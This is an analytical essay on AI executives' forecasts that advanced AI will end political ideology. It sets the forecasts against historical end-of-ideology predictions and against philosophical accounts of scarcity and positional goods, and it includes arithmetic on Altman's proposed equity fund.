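# Will advanced AI make political ideology obsolete? The arguments and the liberal-democratic critique

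## What the claim says and who has made it

A political ideology, such as socialism, liberalism or conservatism, is a connected set of beliefs about how society should be ordered and who should get what, which people use to guide and justify political action. Since 2022, several heads of companies that build artificial intelligence have forecast that the technology will end, or at least greatly reduce, some ideological disputes. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has put this most bluntly. He told the Wall Street Journal at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos on January 20, 2026, that ideology "will not survive the nature of this technology."

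Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX have made related forecasts, mostly about material plenty. These statements differ a good deal, and some are in tension with each other, so they do not form a single claim that AI will make political ideology obsolete.

Several terms recur in the dispute, and a bakery with ten employees can illustrate them. How the owner and the staff should split the profits of a good year is a distributional question, meaning one about who should get which share of income, wealth, power or other goods. Whether the staff should have a vote in running the bakery is a social-structure question, which concerns who should own, decide and rank above whom, and through which institutions. The split is zero-sum if the profits are fixed, because each extra dollar for the staff is then a dollar less for the owner. The owner has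 an ideology if, for example, they believe that whoever risks the money deserves the profit, that owners should run what they own, and that the government should therefore keep business taxes low, and they vote accordingly. Advanced AI means AI that can do most or all economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. One such system could keep the bakery's books, negotiate its lease and plan its advertising as well as the professionals the owner now pays. The company leaders variously call advanced AI AGI (artificial general intelligence), powerful AI or superintelligence.

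### The Davos remark

Amodei said this at the very end of the interview, in answer to an audience question. Chiang's *Read With Me*, a post on a personal website, reproduces an automatic transcript of the Journal's recording, so readers can see what led up to Amodei's statement.

Earlier in the conversation, Amodei had said the signature of the technology would be very fast economic growth, perhaps 5 or 10 percent a year, alongside something like 10 percent unemployment and rising inequality, a combination that has almost never occurred. He could not see how government would avoid playing some role if so many workers were displaced. He said the much larger economy would provide the money, and the budget might even balance "without us doing anything." The hard part would be "distributing it to the right people." He advised worrying less about discouraging growth and more about making sure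 everyone shares in it, and admitted that this was the opposite of the prevailing mood.

Then a woman in the audience asked what responsibility AI companies have toward the countries and people that the technology leaves behind, and whether it might include slowing down. Amodei said his nightmare was a "zeroth world country" of about 10 million people, 7 million of them around Silicon Valley, whose economy grows at 50 percent a year while it separates from everyone else's. He wanted the growth to reach Mississippi and poor countries too, and thought both would need some government involvement. The line about ideology followed directly. He then said that the things he was talking about might look "politically coded" today but would become "bipartisan and universal because everyone will recognize the necessity of it." He expected this to happen next year or, if not, the year after.

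So Amodei was predicting that all parties would come to support redistribution and other state help. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared* (2026), a news report excerpt posted that day, includes the growth figures, the nightmare and the call for government help, but nothing on ideology. Amodei also did not suggest that an AI would make the decisions. Asked about his contacts with the Trump administration, he said that Anthropic does not control policy, that the most useful thing it can do is supply data, and that the rest is "left to the public in a democracy."

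Amodei expects everyone to adopt the view that the state should ensure the gains are shared, which is one side's position in a very old argument. If he is right, the argument ends because that side wins. People would still hold beliefs about who should get what, and those beliefs would still guide political action, but everyone would hold the same ones, at least on this point.

Amodei made a milder version of the forecast in a statement on Anthropic's website. He called for "policy over politics" in handling AI's effects on society, and said that leaders across the spectrum "want the same thing," namely that powerful AI should benefit the American people and that America should keep its lead. This agreement is very general, and politicians who share it still disagree about which Americans should benefit, by how much and at whose expense. Anthropic's later work treats how to distribute the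 benefits as an unresolved problem. *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the sharing of abundance as "the central economic challenge," and Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei published his own proposals alongside new ones from the company in June 2026.

### Hassabis, Altman and Musk on abundance

Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has the most detailed picture of plenty, which he calls "radical abundance." He laid out the steps in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, an interview for Time (Perrigo, 2025). AI would help scientists develop nuclear fusion, better batteries and superconductors, making energy almost free. Cheap energy would make it affordable to remove the salt from seawater, ending water shortages, and to split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. Cheap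 rockets would then open up the asteroids for mining, although Hassabis allowed decades for building all this. People would no longer be in a zero-sum contest over resources, whose scarcity he considers a major source of both conflict and inequality.

Perrigo objected that this did not address inequality at all, since somebody will own the asteroid mines and land is finite. Hassabis then narrowed his claim. He said the game would stop being zero-sum "at least from a resource perspective," but people would probably still want power, and that "has to be addressed politically." He was pretty sure the new situation would call for a new political philosophy. He has continued to forecast radical abundance, for instance in a February podcast with Fortune (2026), where he said a turbulent decade would come first.

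In the Time interview, Hassabis also said that he did not expect people to "get collective action together quick enough" on climate change, and that he saw no way out except more technology. He compared AI to the cavalry. The idea is that technology can remove a problem that politics has failed to solve, without anyone changing their mind about who should cut emissions and who should pay.

Altman entered the debate after Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, said that there should not be billionaires. On July 4, 2025, Altman posted on X that he would rather hear how candidates will "make everyone have the stuff billionaires have," and added, in a line quoted by Fortune (2025), "I believe in techno-capitalism." In the longer extract in Political Wire's *Sam Altman Says He’s ‘Politically Homeless’* (2025), he argues for encouraging people to make a lot of money and finding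 ways to distribute the wealth widely, and says that nobody can keep raising the floor for long without also raising the ceiling. He also declared himself politically homeless. *Sam Altman slams Democratic Party, declares himself ‘politically homeless’* (Lutz, 2025) treated the post as a public break with the Democrats and a sign of Silicon Valley's drift to the right.

The wish to give everyone what billionaires have expresses the idea that gaps stop mattering once everybody has enough. That idea applies better to yachts and medical care than to control of a large company. Techno-capitalism is an ideology by any reasonable definition. It links a view of how wealth arises to a view of who should get it, and Altman used it to explain why one party had lost his support.

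Eight months later, Altman sounded much less sure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reported his remarks at an infrastructure conference in Washington on March 11, 2026. Altman said he kept thinking about an observation he had read online, that people have spent centuries, perhaps millennia, learning how to structure society to manage scarcity and now have to learn quickly how to manage abundance. He also said that capitalism has relied on some balance of power between labor and capital, and that the balance changes if it is hard to outwork a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models. "I don't think anyone knows what to do," he said, and he predicted "very intense and uncomfortable debates" over the next few years. On this account, abundance reopens a question about how to structure society that had been roughly settled. Altman had proposed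 ways of taxing and sharing AI's gains in a 2021 essay, and by June 2026, according to Fortune, he had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss giving the public an ownership stake in AI.

Musk's forecasts have been the most sweeping, and they have become more so over time. In 2016 he thought automation would probably lead to a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. In November 2023 he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the income would be high instead of basic, and that the technology would be "an equalizer" because everybody would have access to it (Fortune, 2023). In Paris in May 2024, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*, he said that in a benign scenario probably nobody would have a job and there would be "no shortage of goods or services."

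In late 2025, Musk told one audience that money itself would "stop being relevant." He took as his model Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which Fortune (2025) described as the work of a self-proclaimed socialist. On a podcast, he said that money is "a database for labor allocation" (Fortune, 2025), a record used to direct people's work toward what others want. If AI and robots can satisfy every need, there is no human labor left to direct, so money loses its use.

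On September 29, 2026, outside the White House, Musk promised an "age of abundance" in which everyone in the world could have better medical care than he has. A reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied that jobs have always changed. Stanciuc (2026), in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*, compares this promise with American figures. The country spends almost twice as much per person on healthcare as comparable rich countries, yet its people live about 3.7 years less, and about 26.7 million of them were uninsured for the whole of the previous year. These figures are a fair reason to doubt that producing plenty of something ensures that everyone gets it.

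The latest version dates from December 6, 2026, when Musk raised the forecast to "universal epic income" on Tim Pool's show (Gioino, 2026, *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income*). He said this income was five to ten years away and would be enough to take anyone to the moon or Mars. He said of his own wealth that even he cannot buy a better phone than other people can, and that robots and superintelligence would make the whole matter "moot" because everyone would have as much as they want. When Pool asked where the average person would get the buying power, Musk answered that people could rent robots and live off what the robots earn. Gioino points out that Musk said nothing about the drivers and contractors whom the robots put out of work.

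Universal high income is hard to reconcile with the end of money, and even harder to reconcile with the end of politics. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* describes such proposals as a guaranteed paycheck from the federal government. Somebody has to decide how large that paycheck is and whom to tax for it, and these are traditional questions of distribution.

Musk's argument about the national debt is stronger. He argues that low birth rates and the cost of benefits for older people will bankrupt the United States even if the government eliminates all waste, and that only AI and robots can prevent this. Amodei made nearly the same point when he said that the budget might balance by itself. American politicians have fought for decades over whether to raise taxes or cut spending. Growth of 10 percent a year would let them avoid both, at least for a while,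 so people who expect such growth understandably also expect some old political disputes to fade.

### Three things "obsolete" could mean

The disputes might vanish without anybody winning them, as family quarrels over who had run up the long-distance phone bill did once calls became almost free. Musk's "moot" fits this version of the claim. Amodei's "universal" partly fits it, although he expects the disputes to end in agreement.

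The disputes might instead continue but matter less. Catholics and Protestants in most of Europe still disagree about what happens to the bread at communion, but they no longer fight wars over it, and hardly anyone's job depends on the answer. What Hassabis told Time fits this description best, because the struggle for power would continue without the competition for resources that is one of its main causes.

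The remaining possibility is that someone else settles them. Voters disagree about interest rates as much as they ever did, but in many countries a central bank committee sets the rates, and no election decides them directly. Voters' opinions become obsolete only in the sense that they no longer determine the outcome.

It matters which of these a speaker means, because evidence for one may not support another. A machine that made food free would end most quarrels over food, but people could still disagree about who should own the machine, and free food would not be a reason to let the machine decide.

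### Three arguments inside one claim

The *abundance argument* is that AI will produce so much that people will stop fighting over shares. Scarcity makes one person's gain another person's loss, so ending it would remove the reason to fight. Musk supports this argument almost without qualification, while Hassabis supports it only for energy, water and materials. Altman's 2025 line about the stuff billionaires have is a version of it, but his 2026 remarks count against it.

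The *convergence argument* is that AI's effects will be so obvious that people of all parties will accept the same policies, even if their values don't change. A conservative who fears disorder and a socialist who hates inequality might both see 10 percent unemployment in a booming economy and conclude that the state has to share out some of the gains. Of the four men, Amodei is almost the only one who makes this argument.

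The *judgement argument* is that AI will find the right answers to political questions better than politics does. If these questions have right answers and AI is better at finding them, then settling them by voting and bargaining seems to mean choosing worse answers. The four have said almost nothing that directly supports this argument. The closest is Altman's forecast, as paraphrased by Lichtenberg, that presidents, chief executives and top scientists will one day be unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI. But a president who relies on advice still makes the decision. Amodei also speculated in a 2024 essay, as one possibility among several, that AI systems might one day distribute resources to people.

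The abundance and convergence arguments for this claim conflict. Musk predicts so much of everything that nobody will need to care how it is divided, while Amodei expects the division to become too urgent to ignore. Both could be right about different decades, with a painful shortage of jobs first and universal plenty later, but not about the same moment.

### How much the leaders actually said

Amodei said that ideology would not survive. Musk said that money would stop mattering and that AI would make the gap between him and everyone else moot. Hassabis predicted an end to zero-sum competition for resources, and Altman said that he would rather spread billionaires' goods than abolish billionaires. These are their own statements, but the general claim that advanced AI will make political ideology as such obsolete is a reconstruction, and so is the combination of the three arguments into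 one case. The judgement argument comes almost entirely from critics, who see in the forecasts a wish to take political questions out of politics. None of the four men proposes in these statements that an AI should settle those questions.

Hassabis fits the general claim least well, because he keeps saying that the political questions are open and that people like him should not answer them alone. He and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in Fortune (November 2024) that philosophers, ethicists and social scientists must have a place in the conversation about AI's future. He told Perrigo that top economists should be thinking much harder about distribution, that he had not spent much time on that question himself, and that the world needs some great new philosophers. At the Davos meeting where Amodei spoke, Hassabis called the period after AGI arrives "uncharted territory" on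 a panel that the World Economic Forum transcribed.

Hassabis's fullest statement is the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Most of it concerns a proposed body for testing AI models. Near the end, Hassabis lists questions that would remain even if all the technical problems were solved: which economic models would let everyone thrive in a world beyond scarcity, what values people want to live by, and where they would find meaning and purpose. Resolving these, he writes, "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone." The first question is about distribution, and he asks it about a world that already has abundance.

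Some evidence still supports the critics' reading. Amodei's sentence was broad, and he followed it with "It won't survive reality," which sounds like more than a forecast about welfare policy. At the close of the Time interview, Perrigo suggested to Hassabis that Western citizens won democracy largely because they could withhold their labor and threaten to overthrow the state, and that AGI might take both powers away. Hassabis replied, "Maybe we have to evolve to something else that's better, I don't know." He said democracy has its problems and is no panacea. He could say what was going to happen technologically, but he offered no view on what might replace democracy or who would choose it, beyond the need for a new philosophy of how to live.

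## Earlier predictions that progress would end ideology

For about two hundred years, people have predicted that science, industry or prosperity would end the great political arguments. Five of these predictions are old enough to check, and each uses reasoning similar to some in current forecasts about AI. None came fully true, although several got something important right.

### The administration of things

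Henri de Saint-Simon, a French aristocrat who wrote in the decades after the Revolution, wanted scientists and industrialists to run society. Writers usually credit him with the slogan that the government of persons will give way to the administration of things. Kafka's *The Administration of Things* traces the earliest version to an 1822 essay that Auguste Comte, later a founder of sociology, wrote at Saint-Simon's request.

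Comte blamed political turmoil on arbitrary power, and he thought any government could be arbitrary, including one in which the people ruled themselves. In his plan, scientists would study society as they studied nature and find the laws of its development, and industrialists would then rebuild institutions to fit those laws. Comte expected no resistance because he thought nobody would be so insane as to revolt knowingly "against the nature of things." His plan is an early form of the judgement argument, with scientists in the place of AI.

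Half a century later, Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels gave the slogan a different basis in *Anti-Dühring*, one much closer to the abundance argument. He argued that when work yields barely more than people need to survive, most people have to work nearly all the time. A small class escapes this, takes charge of everything else, from law to science, and uses the state to hold the others down. Modern machinery can produce so much that nobody needs such a class any more. Once the workers take over the factories and run them according to a plan, the state has no one left to repress and "dies out." Engels also wrote that better machinery was "making human labour superfluous," which under capitalism meant unemployment and low wages. He believed in 1877 that industry was already productive enough for classes to disappear.

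Engels correctly predicted that production would keep growing and that salaried managers would take over the running of companies from their owners. But states grew too. British government spending rose from about a tenth of national income in the 1870s to more than four tenths today. The Soviet state took over the factories in Engels's name and did not die out. Stalin said in 1939 that Engels's formula assumed socialism had won everywhere, and that a country surrounded by capitalist enemies still needed an army, spies and "well-organized punitive organs." The French sociologist Raymond Aron, whom Kafka quotes, thought the problem was more basic, because a state that wants to administer all objects must also control all individuals.

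A defender of Engels can fairly answer that Russia was poor, so the abundance he required never arrived there. But more production would not fix another weakness in Engels's plan. He expected society to produce "according to the needs of the community and of each individual," as if everyone agreed what those needs were. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued in 1958 that if people agree on ends, only questions of means remain, and experts or machines can settle those. If people disagree, somebody has to decide whether the steel goes into hospitals or tractors, and those who wanted the other thing have to accept the decision, which is still the government of persons.

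### Engineers and energy certificates

The American Technocracy movement tried to take this decision out of politics by measuring the economy in energy instead of money. Its leader, Howard Scott, became briefly famous in the winter of 1932–33, when about a quarter of American workers had no job even though factories and farms could still produce. Scott blamed the price system. He argued that money is an unreliable measure of what an economy can make, while energy is a physical quantity that engineers can count.

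Under the movement's scheme, there would be no politicians. Engineers would work out how much energy North America could use over a fixed period, set aside what industry and public services needed, and divide the rest equally among all adults as energy certificates. Nobody could save, lend or give away a certificate. Buying a good would use up certificates equal to the energy it took to make, and the engineers would use the record of purchases to decide what to produce next. People would work four hours a day, four days a week, from age 25 to 45.

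Scott correctly predicted that machines would go on replacing workers in farming and manufacturing, but he was wrong that the price system was about to collapse. Columbia University, which had housed his survey of energy use, cut ties with him in January 1933, and reporters found that he had exaggerated his qualifications. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal then offered the unemployed help through ordinary politics, and the movement shrank to a small organization.

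Energy accounting would also have left the hard choices open. A cottage on a beach and the same cottage beside a rail yard take equal energy to build, so they would cost the same number of certificates. Far more people would want the one on the beach, and the engineers would need some other rule for deciding who gets it. Scott's followers also made a choice about distribution when they proposed equal shares. However precisely they measured the continent's energy, they could not have learned from it whether a surgeon, a child's carer and a man who refuses to work should all receive the same amount.

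### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The economist John Maynard Keynes also wrote during the Depression, but he thought the slump was a distraction from the long-run trend. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that compound growth would make the standard of life in "progressive countries" four to eight times as high within a hundred years. Capital growing at 2 percent a year multiplies more than sevenfold in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was also improving by more than 1 percent a year. He expected this growth to solve, or nearly solve, humanity's "economic problem," the struggle for subsistence. A fifteen-hour week would then be enough to satisfy people's habit of working.

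The first number has held up very well. With a few years of the forecast period left, output per person is between four and five times its 1930 level in Britain and roughly seven times in the United States. Keynes had assumed no important wars or increase in population, but his forecast came true despite a world war and a quadrupling of the world's population.

The second number is badly off. The average working week, counting part-time workers, is about 32 hours in Britain and 34 in the United States, compared with about 47 for a full-time British worker when Keynes wrote. His prediction looks somewhat better averaged over all British adults, including students and pensioners, who do roughly 20 hours of paid work a week, since he wanted the remaining work shared as widely as possible. People have taken much of their extra leisure as longer education and retirement.

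Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes part of the shortfall to distribution, because the well-off have captured most of the productivity gains since the 1980s, when hours stopped falling. A fivefold rise in the average does not help a worker whose own pay has barely moved. Another part of the explanation comes from Keynes himself, who distinguished the needs people feel regardless of what their neighbors have from those they feel only because satisfying them lifts them above their neighbors. He admitted that the second kind might be insatiable, but he seems to have underestimated how much of life they would take up.

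Keynes is usually remembered for predicting the end of economic conflict, and he hoped that economics would become a matter for specialists, "like dentistry." But he also wrote that people put up with unjust customs about wealth and reward only because these help capital to accumulate, and that a rich society would be free to discard them. Deciding which customs to discard is a traditional political argument. Altman's remark in 2026 that people must now learn to manage abundance also suggests that abundance leaves political choices to make.

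### The consensus of the 1950s

By 1960 some intellectuals thought ideological argument had more or less ended. Daniel Bell, an American sociologist who had joined a socialist youth league at 13, wrote in *The End of Ideology* that the old passions were spent. He reported "a rough consensus among intellectuals on political issues" in which they accepted a welfare state, decentralized power, political pluralism and a mixed economy, where private business operates alongside a large public sector. Hughes (1960) reviewed the book in *End of an Epoch*, took this passage as its central thesis and judged it "far from proved."

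Bell thought the consensus had emerged because Stalin's show trials, the Nazi-Soviet pact and the crushing of the Hungarian uprising had discredited communism, and reform had made capitalism tolerable. The workers, whose grievances had once driven radical politics, were now more satisfied with society than the intellectuals were. This account resembles the convergence argument in that people looked at the same facts and most ended up supporting the same institutions.

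Bell used "ideology" narrowly, to mean a total view of the world that people hold with passion. Sainsbury (1986), in *The End of Ideology Debate Revisited*, found that many writers on Bell's side used the word similarly, so they counted a decline in passion as a decline of ideology itself. Two of Bell's allies, Seymour Martin Lipset and Herbert Tingsten, even described the new consensus as an ideology, which it plainly was in the ordinary, wider sense of the word.

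The consensus did exist for a time. According to Project Syndicate's *The Third Way*, Christian Democrats and even conservative parties in Europe adopted the tenets of social democracy, which lost momentum only in the early 1980s, after a decade of high inflation and unemployment. Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan then won elections by attacking parts of the settlement that Bell had thought secure.

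Conflicts in the later 1960s had already cast doubt on the prediction that progress would end ideology. Americans fought over civil rights, the Vietnam War and the position of women. In May 1968 millions of French workers joined protesting students in a general strike, although the French economy had been growing by about 5 percent a year. These people were richer than their parents had been, and many of their demands concerned authority: who could send young men to war, who gave orders in a factory or a university, and whose rights the law protected.

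Bell was not much impressed by this as a refutation. In *The End of Ideology Revisited (Part I)* (1988), he complained that his book was better known for its title than its contents, and pointed out that he had forecast new ideologies from the Third World. Aron's verdict, which Bell reprinted in a note, seems about right. Aron held that nobody had shown that any complete system was ready to replace Marxism-Leninism, but that its weakening had encouraged widespread protest instead of pragmatic politics.

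### Announcing the end as an ideological act

The sociologist C. Wright Mills (1960), in *Letter to the New Left*, had attacked the thesis before most of this happened. He called it "a slogan of complacency" that described a few circles of intellectuals in rich countries, and said that audiences in Latin America, Africa or Asia would laugh at it. He argued that the only ideology that had really ended for its proponents was their own former socialism, and that they examined other people's assumptions but not their own. Students for a Democratic Society, which became the best-known American student protest group, circulated mimeographed copies of the letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critic and Crusader*.

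Mills also wrote that the end of ideology was "of course itself an ideology." The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed this point in his 1971 book *Against the Self-Images of the Age*. According to Eagleton's summary of the book in *Alasdair MacIntyre's absent centre* (1971), MacIntyre thought that Christianity, psychoanalysis and Marxism had all failed, so he was unlikely to be defending an old faith.

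For MacIntyre, an ideology describes what society is like in general, connects that description to how people should act, and forms part of how a group understands its own place in the world. The end-of-ideology thesis did all three. It described Western societies as having solved their fundamental problems, implied that sensible people should adjust the details and distrust grand schemes, and let a particular group of Cold War intellectuals see themselves as the realists.

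Suppose the owner of the bakery tells the staff that the old quarrel between owners and workers is over and that they now need to discuss only good management. Even if the staff have stopped quarrelling, the owner is treating ownership of the bakery and the right to choose its managers as settled, and making anyone who questions them look out of date. This favors the owner's side of the quarrel. A forecast can have the same effect if it persuades people that organizing for or against something is a waste of time.

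The forecast could still be true. An announcement can be accurate even if it serves somebody's interests, and the quarrel at the bakery might never return. MacIntyre's point is a reason to ask what a speaker is treating as settled, and to check separately whether it is.

### The end of history

Francis Fukuyama, then a US State Department official, published "The End of History?" in the summer of 1989, a few months before the Berlin Wall fell. He argued that the contest over the best form of government was finished, though events would continue, because fascism and communism had failed and liberal democracy had no rival left with universal appeal. He expected politics to turn into economic calculation and "the endless solving of technical problems." In his 1992 book, he explained this by arguing that modern science and industry push countries toward markets, while people's desire to be recognized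 as equals pushes countries toward democracy.

This prediction looked right for about fifteen years. The number of electoral democracies rose from about 70 to about 120, and even China's communists embraced markets. But since the mid-2000s, freedom has declined around the world by most measures, and China has grown rich without competitive elections. Ralf Dahrendorf wrote in *The End of Secularism* that nobody who celebrated the end of ideology, in the 1950s or the 1990s, foresaw religion returning to politics "with a vengeance." That is slightly unfair to Fukuyama, who considered religion and nationalism in 1989 but decided they were not serious rivals.

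Fukuyama has revised the argument several times. In 1999 he wrote that history could not end while natural science continued, since biotechnology might change the human nature his case depended on. In 2014 he stressed that established democracies can decay, with the United States as his main example, and in 2018 he attributed much of the new conflict to groups demanding recognition of their dignity. He still thinks liberal democracy is the best system available, but in his later work the desire for recognition, which he had expected to lead countries to democracy, also divides democracies.

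### How much the record proves

Five failed predictions are a reason for caution about the next one, but they are a small sample, and people mostly remember such predictions when they fail. Some political conflicts have ended. The German article *Das Ende der Ideologien und der amerikanische Sonderweg* accepts that prophecies of a post-ideological age have always been wrong, but finds that little remains of the classical ideologies of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

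The age of the hope proves even less, since people dreamed of flying for thousands of years before anyone built an airplane. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, compares the promises of AI leaders to those of Renaissance alchemists and borrows the writer Adam Becker's phrase "ideology of technological salvation." An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a better historical argument. It describes AI as a new way of organizing relations among people and predicts that, like markets and bureaucracies, AI will ease some social problems, worsen others and create new ones.

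The best reply from those who expect AI to end ideology is that it could replace people in ways earlier advances could not. Steam engines, assembly lines and bureaucracies all needed people to run them, and none could replace human labor and judgement in general. Advanced AI could, by definition, do so at least for mental work, and with capable robots it might do most physical work too. If the earlier predictions failed because the machines weren't good enough, their failure is weak evidence against the same prediction about AI.

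A good explanation for why the leisure Keynes predicted never arrived is that machines made workers more productive but still needed them, so employers kept hiring and people kept working for the pay. This does not explain why the well-off took most of the gains, and machines that need no workers could make that inequality worse.

The reply also covers half of what was wrong with Technocracy. Engineers with slide rules could not have tracked a continent's output from week to week, and an AI system perhaps could. But more people would still want a cottage on a particular beach than the beach had room for. In Engels's case, the reply accounts for the scarcity and for the planners' inability to cope with it, but hardly for the secret police, since a lack of good machinery was not why Stalin kept his "punitive organs."

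The reply explains almost nothing about why Bell and Fukuyama were wrong. Neither had claimed that machines would take over human work, so a defender may say that their mistakes are irrelevant. But both expected people to settle down once they had prosperity and decent institutions, and many people who had these things found others to fight about, including war, race, religion and national pride. The French strikers of 1968 were disputing who should give the orders, and more capable machines would not have settled that question.

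## Does abundance end disputes over distribution?

The abundance argument works only if disputes over distribution come from scarcity and advanced AI removes the scarcity of everything people fight over. The first claim has good philosophical support, but the second is much weaker.

### Scarcity as the source of disputes

In book III of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic account of why people need rules about property. He gave two reasons: nature supplies less than people want, and people care far more about themselves and their friends than about strangers. If either condition were absent, the rules would be unnecessary. A loving family can share a small loaf without them, and even selfish people don't need them for air, because there is enough for everyone.

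In section 3 of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume came close to the modern abundance argument. He imagined nature supplying everyone with so much food, clothing and every other convenience that nobody had to work for them. He thought nobody would then bother to divide goods, because everyone would have "already more than enough." If a stranger took a man's coat, the man would reach for another just as good. Hume also pointed out that nobody owns the air, and that people treat land the same way in fertile countries with few inhabitants. Nobody needs to own the open sea either, because ships can cross it without using it up.

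The political philosopher John Rawls adopted Hume's account in section 22 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called the conditions under which questions of justice arise the "circumstances of justice." One of them is moderate scarcity, in which resources are scarce enough that people need to cooperate but not so scarce that cooperation breaks down. Another is that people have different life plans and make conflicting claims on the available resources. Rawls also noted that they differ in their religious, philosophical and political beliefs.

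A world without any scarcity probably would have no disputes over shares. But scarcity depends on what people want as well as what exists. Hume's imaginary world has plenty of food and clothing, but not everyone who wants to be king can be. His real cases also show that abundant things can become scarce. Land stops being free once enough people arrive. The fish in the open sea seemed inexhaustible until people built trawlers that could exhaust them, and between 1958 and 1976 Britain and Iceland repeatedly sent ships against each other in disputes over cod.

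### Altman's plan and its arithmetic

*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) is the most detailed version of the abundance argument, and it combines falling prices with a public fund. Moore's law is the observation that, for decades, computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asks readers to imagine the price of housing, education, food and clothing halving at that rate. After twenty years, a $400,000 house would sell for about $400. He expects prices to fall because labor is a large part of the cost of most things, so robots that replace workers make goods cheaper, and robots that build robots make the robots cheaper too. His example, in which robots use solar power and materials from the site to build a house, assumes the site is "land you already own."

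Permanently falling prices would also create a new dispute between borrowers and lenders. In March 2026, Altman predicted a "forever deflationary world" (Fortune, 2026). Debts stay fixed in dollars when prices fall. If prices and wages halved, a family with a $300,000 mortgage would owe twice as many years of work, and its lender would gain by the same amount.

Altman doesn't think cheap goods are enough. He writes that power will shift from labor to capital and that most people will end up worse off unless policy changes. He therefore proposes an American Equity Fund. Every year, companies above a certain value would give the fund new shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5 percent of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute both to all citizens over 18. He estimates that after ten years each adult would receive about $13,500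 a year.

| Step | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Value after doubling in ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| Value after a 15 percent fall caused by the tax | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly revenue at 2.5 percent | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Yearly payment to each of 250 million adults | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

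The doubling and the 15 percent fall are forecasts, but the tax rate is a political choice. At 1 percent the payment would be $5,440, and at 5 percent it would be $27,200, assuming the value of companies and land fell no further. Who receives the money is also a political choice. Altman promises it to citizens but divides it among all adults. Excluding the roughly 20 million adult noncitizens in the United States would raise everyone else's payment by about $1,200, while including children would cut the payment to a little over $10,000. Altman also doesn't say how large a company has to be before it pays the tax.

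Shareholders would have reason to fight the plan, since each year's new shares would dilute their own. A founder who owned 10 percent of a company and never sold any shares would own about 7.8 percent after ten years. Altman worries about the opposite danger, that people would keep voting themselves more money, and suggests a constitutional amendment to limit the range of the tax. But an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so Americans would have to settle the argument over shares before they could remove it from ordinary politics.

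The dispute over how to distribute the wealth from AI is not close to being settled. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI proposed a national wealth fund in 2026, with AI companies providing part of the initial money and citizens receiving the returns directly. In June, Fortune reported that Bernie Sanders wanted to pay people $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies.

Altman has a better argument about growth. He says that when an economy barely grows, people can gain only by voting money away from each other, and that fast growth leads to far fewer "dogfights." The economist Benjamin Friedman offers some support in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), where he argues that Western societies have tended to become more tolerant and generous when most people's incomes were rising, and less so when they stagnated. The great exception is the Depression of the 1930s,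 which produced the New Deal, and Altman uses that episode as his precedent for a new safety net. Friedman's argument also depends on most people sharing in the growth, which Altman's fund is supposed to achieve.

### Goods that machines cannot multiply

Robots could not make room on one beach for everyone who wants a cottage there, and neither could the Technocracy movement's engineers. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, the economist Fred Hirsch argued that growth can never satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. He called these positional goods, meaning goods whose value depends on having more or better than others. His definition, quoted in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, also includes anything "subject to congestion or crowding through more extensive use." Cars fit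 this part of the definition because each is worth less to its owner once everyone else has one.

Shaharit's review essay *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016) takes its title from Hirsch's image of a crowd in which each person stretches to see over the others. The essay contrasts watching an ice hockey team on television with getting a ticket to the game. Millions can watch the broadcast without spoiling it for each other, but the arena has a fixed number of seats.

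Suppose a lake has room for 10 houses, and 100 households want one. Each household will spend up to a quarter of its income to live there. The ten richest get the houses, and each pays just enough to outbid the eleventh. If the eleventh household earns $200,000 a year, it will bid up to $50,000 a year, so that is roughly the price. Now AI raises every income tenfold. The eleventh household earns $2 million and will bid up to $500,000, so the price also rises tenfold and the same ten households get the houses.

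All hundred households are far richer in other ways, but the growth hasn't let one more family live on the lake. The price of living there could rise more than tenfold, because households that spend less of their income on food and medicine can bid more of it for the lake. An equal payment from Altman's fund wouldn't change who lives there, because the households would still rank the same from richest to poorest. Changing who gets the lakefront would take a political decision to tax the richest households until others overtook them, hold a lottery, or make the shore a public park.

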